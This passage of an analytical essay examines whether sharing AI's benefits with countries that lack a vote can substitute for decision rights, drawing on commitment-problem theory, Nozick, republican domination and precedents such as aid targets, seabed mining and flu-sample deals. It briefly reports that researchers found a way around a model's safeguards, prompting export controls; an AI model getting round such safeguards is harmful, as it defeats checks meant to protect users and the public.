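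Sharing technology may also intensify a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which it encourages a weaker rival to compete by narrowing the leader's advantage. In the earlier racing model with public capabilities, a team with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5 (0.4/0.8). Cash that halves the enmity raises safety to 1, but shared technology that halves both the enmity and the lead leaves safety at 0.5.

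### Combining access with safety

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in December 2025, has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

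A companion post, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), proposed steps for India's AI summit in February 2026, including computing credits, shared multilingual models and patent pools like those that have made some medicines cheaper. The post also asked governments to commit to open-weight models, but warned that openness needs safeguards to avoid spreading risks.

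The second and third pillars conflict most over open weights, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published. That hardly matters for N-ATLAS, a Nigerian multilingual model that the post praises, but it would matter for a system as good at hacking as Mythos. The framework is therefore easiest to apply to models well behind the frontier, even though exclusion from decisions is most serious at the frontier.

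Some benefits carry little risk. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet connections and with narrow applications for health, farming and public services. Some low-risk benefits also make the giver safer. They suggest sharing AI for cyber defence, and note that the United States already gives other governments, including China's, satellite-tracking data to prevent collisions in space.

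ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support unless the same bargain includes access to AI. It calls for rich countries to help others adapt open models and to pool computing power by region. If that is right, safety rules need compensation to win broad support, even though compensation could also undermine them. But a country can accept such a bargain and still have no say in what the rules require.

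### Redundancy, cost, rivalry and coercion

Compensation could be redundant, since markets already spread AI widely. By the time of the GovAI report, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2. Price was still a barrier in January 2025, when a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries. But the cost of using a model of a given ability has been falling quickly.

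The Windfall Trust doubts that cheap AI would be enough. Smartphones are common even in villages that are still poor, where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation. If AI also destroys jobs in poorer countries, cheaper goods will only partly make up for the loss.

Cost is a more familiar obstacle. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Many benefits are also useful only in combination with others. Free computing power is of little use without engineers, and about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose AI development funds run by the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, which could pay for several of these things together, but someone would still have to provide the money.

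Governments also have competing aims. The United States restricts chip exports while promoting American AI in markets where it competes with China. It is likely to offer the most help to the countries most important to that competition, which may not be the poorest or the most exposed to AI's risks.

Finally, the giver can use a benefit to coerce the recipient. Once a country's hospitals and ministries rely on a foreign model, the supplier's government can threaten to cut off access, as the order of June 2026 showed. Dennis and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which a powerful state restricts trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offers to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that earlier schemes in health and space rarely reduced imbalances of power, and that "sharing" may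 only reproduce dependency.

### Can payment justify a risk of catastrophe?

A developer can repay the money if its AI agent empties a bank in Barbados, but after a global catastrophe caused by AI, there may be nobody left to pay or to receive payment. Compensation for that kind of harm would have to be paid in advance, in exchange for bearing the risk.

In the earlier example, a release carries a 1% chance of disaster, the developer's country expects to gain 3.95 units, and every other country expects to lose about 0.5. An advance payment of that size would leave a country no worse off in expectation, but the developer's country could afford to pay only seven countries. Paying all 192 other members of the UN would take 97 units. A strict duty to compensate every country would therefore stop this release, even if no other country had a vote on it.

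The philosopher Robert Nozick saw several problems with allowing people to impose harms as long as they pay for them. One is that the payment tends to be too low when those harmed have no right to refuse. Suppose the release exposes only one other country. Any payment between 0.5 and 3.95 would leave both sides better off, but full compensation stops at 0.5, and the developer's country keeps the rest of the gain. If the release needed the other country's consent, that country could bargain for a share of that gain, so the right to refuse is itself worth money.

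Nozick's other reasons concern fear and death. If a stranger says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. A rule that permitted such attacks would frighten many people who were never attacked, and no particular attacker would owe them anything. Some injuries, most obviously death, cannot be compensated.

Nozick did defend compensation in another case, where one group forbids another to do something risky. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his example of a society without a state, in which most people hire the same private agency to protect them. The agency may stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights, because doing so could lead to open conflict, but it must compensate the outsiders for the restriction.

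This reasoning supports paying countries that agree not to train frontier models, as in *Chips for Peace*, but it doesn't support exposing those countries to danger from models that others train. If frontier training is the risky activity, the same reasoning would let the rest of the world forbid it, though the world might owe the developers something for their loss. Nozick thought, however, that someone who is forbidden to play Russian roulette on others is owed no compensation. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, contends that the argument fails at every step.

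### How much risk needs consent?

*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) reports that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk by others, but that trying to state it exactly raises notorious puzzles. Taken strictly, the right would forbid driving, because every driver endangers other people a little. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two possible solutions. One counts only risks above some threshold as violations, and the other allows smaller infringements of rights but requires compensation for all of them. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and argues that the right cannot be defended without a good account of the threshold.

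Frontier AI may be close to any plausible risk threshold. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 1 in 2,600 a year, well above Britain's rough limit of 1 in 10,000 for industrial risks. The median superforecaster's estimate is about 1 in 20,500 a year, below the limit. On the higher estimate, developers impose a risk that Britain would hardly accept from a chemical plant, even if the plant compensated its neighbours generously.

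The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Critics object that almost any decision could affect almost anyone, so a literal reading would give everyone a vote on everything. That objection is weaker for a risk of extinction, which would affect everyone, than for a routine product release. Some versions of the principle give people influence in proportion to their stake, which would justify wide votes on catastrophic risks and narrower ones on other matters.

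The Collective Intelligence Project's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* treats sharing AI's benefits and democratising its governance as separate goals. It argues that the public should help decide difficult questions of value, such as how much innovation to give up for safety. Paying people, however much, doesn't give them a say in those decisions.

### Depending on a kind master

Republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party, offers the most direct argument that compensation is not enough. Republicans hold that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with his choices, even if that power is never used. They call this condition domination. The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. The slave is still dominated because his freedom depends entirely on the master's goodwill.

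Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, apply the idea to risk. One example is the testing of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where residents had no part in the decision to run the tests. A car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained, "They didn't ask us". Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that such residents are wronged even if no car ever hits them, because their safety depends on people they can't control. They think a risk that creates this relationship is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits.

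If they are right, compensation can make a country richer without removing the wrong. It could make the wrong worse if the country comes to rely on payments that a foreign company or president can stop at will.

A vote may not remove domination either, because a country with one vote among 193 still depends on what the others decide. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that domination comes in degrees, which depend partly on how well safeguards restrain the powerful. An enforceable contract, or a court that can hear complaints, might therefore protect a small country better than a seat in a large assembly. The power to cut off a model at home might also do so, because it gives a country some control over its own exposure. But it would not protect the country from a catastrophe that began elsewhere.

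### The case for taking the money

Many people might still prefer income and health to a share of a vote. For someone who lives on $2 a day, $100 is 50 days' income. Paying 700 million people $100 a year would cost $70 billion a year, which AI profits could conceivably cover if they become very large.

The value of a vote is harder to predict. Suppose 193 countries decide by simple majority, and each of the other 192 is equally likely to vote either way. One country's vote then decides the result about 6% of the time. If each of the others has a 60% chance of voting in favour, this falls to about 0.1%. An individual citizen has only a tiny share of that influence, and most people live in autocracies. A farmer in an autocracy could reasonably think that a vaccine or a cash payment would do more for him than his ruler's seat on an AI council.

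This is the best argument for compensation, but it supports paying people rather than their governments. A ruler who would misuse a vote might also keep grant money for himself. Dennis and colleagues note that payments through governments raise worries about political interference, while direct payments let outsiders decide how to distribute money in another country. An autocrat could also block the payments.

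Paying people an income may also leave the underlying inequality intact. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* draws on the philosopher John Rawls to argue that redistributing income often leaves wealth and influence concentrated among elites. It favours giving people capital and education so that they have some economic power of their own.

A government that holds a decision right can trade it for money or medicine if its people would rather have those, but a government given only money can't buy a vote if the countries that hold votes won't sell. This is a reason to start with decision rights and let countries bargain. But each holder of a veto could demand a lot in return for its consent, and with many holders the bargaining might never end.

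## Can benefits be promised credibly to parties without a vote?

A country that accepts benefits instead of a vote has to trust that they will keep arriving. It gives up its bargaining power at the start, but most of the money or technology would come years later, when the leader in AI may no longer need its cooperation. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides want the deal, but it fails because one of them will later be able to break it and lose little by doing so.

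### Why a sincere promise can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone.

Fearon uses the same reasoning to explain why a declining state might attack a rising one. Even if it doesn't expect an invasion, the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rising state would gladly promise to be moderate to avoid war, but nothing would hold it to that promise later, so the two states can fight even if they understand each other's motives perfectly. Similarly, other countries could believe that an American president was sincere in promising to share the benefits of AI, yet doubt that his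 successors would keep sharing them once they had little to lose by stopping.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how much a rising party can credibly promise. It can hand over everything there is to share today, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in future than it could then take for itself. Suppose a deal between an AI leader and a country that supplies its chipmaking machines is worth 100. If talks failed today, the leader could secure 50 alone and the supplier 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 20. If the leader will soon be able to secure 85, it can credibly leave the supplier only 15, and the supplier does better by walking away now with 30. If the leader could soon secure only 65, it could credibly offer 35, and the supplier would accept. Bargaining fails when the shift in power (35 in the first case and 15 in the second) is larger than the surplus.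 Promises to share AI's benefits are therefore harder to believe if AI progresses quickly.

The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and claims there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Most excluded countries couldn't fight such a war, but some could refuse to cooperate.

### A deal worth 50 that a country refuses

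Suppose a country would gain 30 by defecting now, perhaps by selling its machines to the leader's rival. The leader offers it 5 a year for ten years, or 50 in total, to stay loyal. But after year two the leader will have other suppliers, and the country will have only enough leverage to enforce 1 a year. The country therefore expects 18 (two years at 5 and eight at 1) and refuses, although both sides would have preferred the full deal. The table shows several ways to close the gap of 12, ignoring interest.

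| Offer | What the country can expect |
|---|---|
| 5 a year for ten years | 5 + 5 + (8 × 1) = 18 |
| The same, plus 12 at once | 12 + 18 = 30 |
| 11 a year for two years, then 3.5 a year | 11 + 11 + (8 × 1) = 30 |
| 5 a year, with a decision right that can enforce 2.5 a year after year two | 5 + 5 + (8 × 2.5) = 30 |
| 5 a year, with a 37.5% chance that the leader pays in full without being forced | 18 + (37.5% × 32) = 30 |

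The third offer still costs the leader 50, so the leader can pay earlier instead of paying more. The decision right only has to preserve enough leverage to enforce half of the promised payments. It might be a veto over the leader's choice of new suppliers, or over the release of models that make the old suppliers unnecessary.

If the leader pays early, the country could take the 12 and then sell its machines to the rival anyway, for a total of 42. A careful leader would pay in instalments as the country gave up its leverage.

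The example fits the Netherlands much better than Barbados. A country that could gain almost nothing by defecting would accept nearly any offer, because even an unreliable promise is better than nothing. Such a country would still make the deal, but because of the commitment problem, much of the promised benefit would probably never arrive.

### Why elites extended the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) describes a similar problem within countries. During the nineteenth century, the threat of revolution in much of Western Europe gave the poor some power over the rich. The rich could have bought peace by redistributing money, but the poor had reason to expect the payments to stop once the unrest had passed. Extending the vote made redistribution more credible because the poor could then defend it at elections, even when they no longer threatened revolt.

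In the same theory, a vote is unnecessary when the threat of revolt is constant, because elites have to keep paying anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state without giving workers real control of the government. A country that always had something the AI leader needed could likewise rely on the leader's promises without a vote.

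A vote doesn't guarantee redistribution, though. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, a later paper by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, found that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality. Extending the vote also brought the poor into a state whose courts and police could enforce its laws against the rich, whereas a council of governments has no comparable way to enforce its decisions.

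The leader could instead give up some of the power that makes its promises hard to believe. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) shows in a formal model that shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over the sources of that power. Fearon finds the same idea in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. In 1772, for example, Austria took part of Poland because it was alarmed by Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire. Such compensation transferred power, which is the reverse of what the safety objection offers, and the Poles who lost territory had no say.

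### The order of June 2026

The US order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models came only days after the company had offered to widen that access. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 organisations, beyond the original 50 or so, could use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software. They were based in more than 15 countries, including India, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. Each had to meet security requirements first, and Anthropic intended to include more overseas organisations in later expansions.

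On 9 June the company released two newer models, Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

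The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials believed the method unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to the company denied this and said officials had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details.

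In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the report's one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic's account is the more detailed of the two, though the company had a commercial interest in getting the order lifted.

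Foreign partners waited longest to get access back. The Next Web reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency learned that it would not get the access Anthropic had offered. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". All were American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners, and the EU had to wait until September.

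To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. It also offered the government earlier access to new models and computing power for testing. The department may reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic made all these commitments to Washington, and the published terms do not protect foreign partners from another cutoff.

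The order was a security measure that also affected American customers, so it wasn't a rich country cheating poorer ones. An 18-day interruption would also be less than 1% of a ten-year promise. But a company can promise foreigners access only for as long as its government allows it.

### The record of earlier promises

In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid by the middle of the decade. The text required only their "best efforts", and the United States never accepted the target. According to the OECD (2026), aid from the main donors fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, to 0.26% of their combined national income. If they had met the target, they would have given about $470 billion instead of $174 billion. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded 0.7%, according to Hellenic Aid's *Preliminary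 Official Development Assistance (ODA) Levels in 2025*.

In 2015 Britain wrote into law a target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but it cut aid to 0.5% in 2021. The law only requires ministers to explain a shortfall to Parliament, where the recipients of the aid have no vote.

Still, $174 billion is a lot to give to countries that can't force anyone to pay. Donors delivered about 49% of the promised share in 2024 and 37% in 2025. If the leader in the earlier example paid the same fraction of what the country couldn't enforce, the country would expect 33.5 at the 2024 rate and accept the deal, but 29.9 at the 2025 rate and refuse. A country that relies on goodwill can lose a large part of its income in one year.

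The law of the sea shows that having votes doesn't guarantee benefits either. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treated minerals on the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies would have to sell their technology on fair commercial terms to developing countries and to an international mining body called the Enterprise, if they couldn't get it on the open market. Developing countries would have a large majority in the assembly of the new seabed authority. But companies from industrial countries owned nearly all the technology, and the United States refused to sign the convention while most other industrial countries held back from ratifying it.

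A 1994 agreement removed the duty to transfer technology, so the Enterprise and developing countries would have to seek it on the open market or through joint ventures. The agreement also divided the authority's council into groups with blocking powers. The holders of any three of the four seats reserved for major investors in seabed mining can stop a decision. With money at stake, rich countries insisted on something close to a veto rather than rely on a promise of fair treatment.

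OpenAI has already broken, or at least heavily revised, a promise of this kind. When it began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to its non-profit parent, whose mission was to benefit humanity. An investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, so if the stake grew to $10 billion, the non-profit would get the other $9 billion.

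OpenAI abolished the cap in a restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit received about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold. It also kept the power to appoint the board. OpenAI argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but no longer did with many competitors. The non-profit may do better under the new terms if profits are moderate, but would probably do worse if they are enormous, which is the case the cap was meant for. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change on the public's behalf and won some concessions, but no one represented the people outside the United States whom the promise was also meant to benefit.

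The 2011 agreement on flu samples, which followed Indonesia's refusal to share its bird flu viruses, has worked better. Vaccine makers that receive samples from the World Health Organization's network sign contracts that typically reserve about 10% of their pandemic vaccine for the WHO, partly as donations and partly at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay the WHO a combined total of about $28 million a year. They have a reason to keep paying because flu viruses keep changing, so they keep needing new samples. The countries that supply the samples therefore keep some of their leverage, like the German workers in Acemoglu and Robinson's account.

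The most valuable part of the agreement is untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009. A company's contract may also be worth little if its government bans exports. In 2021, India held back COVID-19 vaccines that an Indian manufacturer had agreed to supply to poorer countries through the COVAX programme. In June 2026, too, a government stopped a company from delivering what it had promised.

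### Escrow and payment in advance

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the money and releases it when both sides have met agreed conditions. In the earlier example, the leader could deposit 12 with a bank that would pay the country an extra 1.5 a year from year three. The country could then expect 30, and the leader would get its deposit back if the country defected.

Escrow can work even between enemies. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank held at the Bank of England. Algeria authorised the money's release once the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Both sides met their obligations within a day, and anyone could see whether the hostages had left. A deal on AI might last for decades and require a country to "behave responsibly", which is much harder to verify. Whoever decided when to release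 the money would also have considerable power.

Money in escrow also has to be somewhere the leader can't reach. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so a country that feared American pressure would hesitate to rely on an account in New York or London. Escrow also can't hold access to future models.

Payment in advance avoids the need for a trustworthy bank, but the parties would have to agree on a sum before anyone knew how much AI would earn. If profits were a hundred times larger than expected, a country that took cash would have sold its claim far too cheaply. Paying now would also be most credible, but AI companies can least afford it now because they are spending heavily on data centres in the hope of large profits later.

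### Equity without votes

Shares solve the pricing problem because their value rises with the company's. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting private companies develop AGI while encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy stakes in them. Courts already protect shares, so buyers would not have to rely on a new institution. Wealthy, influential investors, including some in rival countries, would also have a personal reason to oppose any government that tried to seize a company.

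A company can divide its profits differently from its votes. In Bostrom's illustration, each class A share has one vote, each class B share 10 and each class C share 1,000. Anyone might be able to buy class A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy the others. If 90% of the shares were class A, 9% class B and 1% class C, the class A shareholders would get 90% of the dividends but have less than 8% of the votes. They could not stop the other owners from reinvesting all the profits, issuing new shares to themselves or selling the best model cheaply to another company they owned.

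Most people in poor countries couldn't afford many shares. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. But a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96, so open investment would still be slightly less unequal.

Forethought's proposed AGI project would give away 10% of its equity to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train large models without permission. Half of these shares would be split equally among the countries and half in proportion to population. If all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified and the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, Barbados would get about $274 million a year, or nearly $1,000 per person. India would get about $10 billion, but only about $7 per person.

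The draft treaty lists influence over decisions only as a benefit for members, so the shares of countries that stay outside apparently carry no votes. Yet members could vote to take those shares away. Under the draft, two thirds of the votes are enough to declare that a country is not in good standing, or to amend the treaty and abolish the reserve. Until newcomers bought voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78% of the votes, and could do either alone. The six-founder rule, which the draft omits, would protect outside countries better because the United States would need five allies, but they would still depend on other countries' votes.

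### Treaties and hostages

A treaty can discourage a government from breaking a promise, because other members may retaliate and the government may find it harder to make its next agreement. But governments can leave treaties, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

Some treaties let foreign investors sue a government before an international tribunal. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company whose assets had come under state control. Russia refused, and more than a decade later the shareholders were still trying to seize Russian property abroad. Foreign shareholders in an American AI company might win a similar ruling and have the same difficulty collecting.

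Bostrom suggests using physical assets as hostages. If the company's data centres were spread across several countries, the hosts could seize them if the United States broke its promise. Several governments might also share a remote kill switch for critical AI hardware. These measures would make the promise somewhat more credible, but they would also give a form of power to whoever hosts a data centre or holds a switch, so a leader that agreed to them would be offering power as well as benefits.

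### If the leader could defeat everyone

Advanced AI might give one country decisive military superiority, meaning it could defeat all the others together while suffering little harm itself. Very few of these arrangements would then bind it.

| Arrangement | What a leader with decisive superiority could do |
|---|---|
| Benefits that people have already used, such as vaccines or schooling | Nothing |
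| Cash or equipment that a country still holds | Take it |
| Escrow | Force the bank or its government to hand over the money |
| Equity | Cancel foreigners' shares, unless its own courts or voters stopped it |
| Treaty | Ignore it |
| Data centres abroad | Capture them or replace them at home |
| A vote or a halt right | Ignore it |

The last row is awkward for defenders of wider decision rights, because a vote restrains a country only if that country obeys the result. A country that could safely ignore its debts could also do so with a vote it lost.

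Such a leader might still be generous. Bostrom notes that if AI made somebody almost unimaginably rich, giving away 0.1% of that wealth could provide everyone on Earth with far more than they could use. Rich countries gave 0.26% of their income in aid even in 2025, so this hope isn't absurd. But Bostrom also warns that nobody knows how states or philanthropists would behave after so large a change. Countries may not feel safe relying on such generosity in the years before the change, when they have to decide whether to cooperate.

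A decision right has one advantage over a payment: its holders could use it before the leader became so powerful. They could insist on a slower training schedule, or refuse to approve a system that would give one government an overwhelming military advantage. In Chadefaux's model, this kind of bargaining over sources of power prevents war. It would have to begin while the leader still needed something from the others, such as Dutch machines or Korean memory chips. The suppliers could ask for protection for countries such as Barbados in return.
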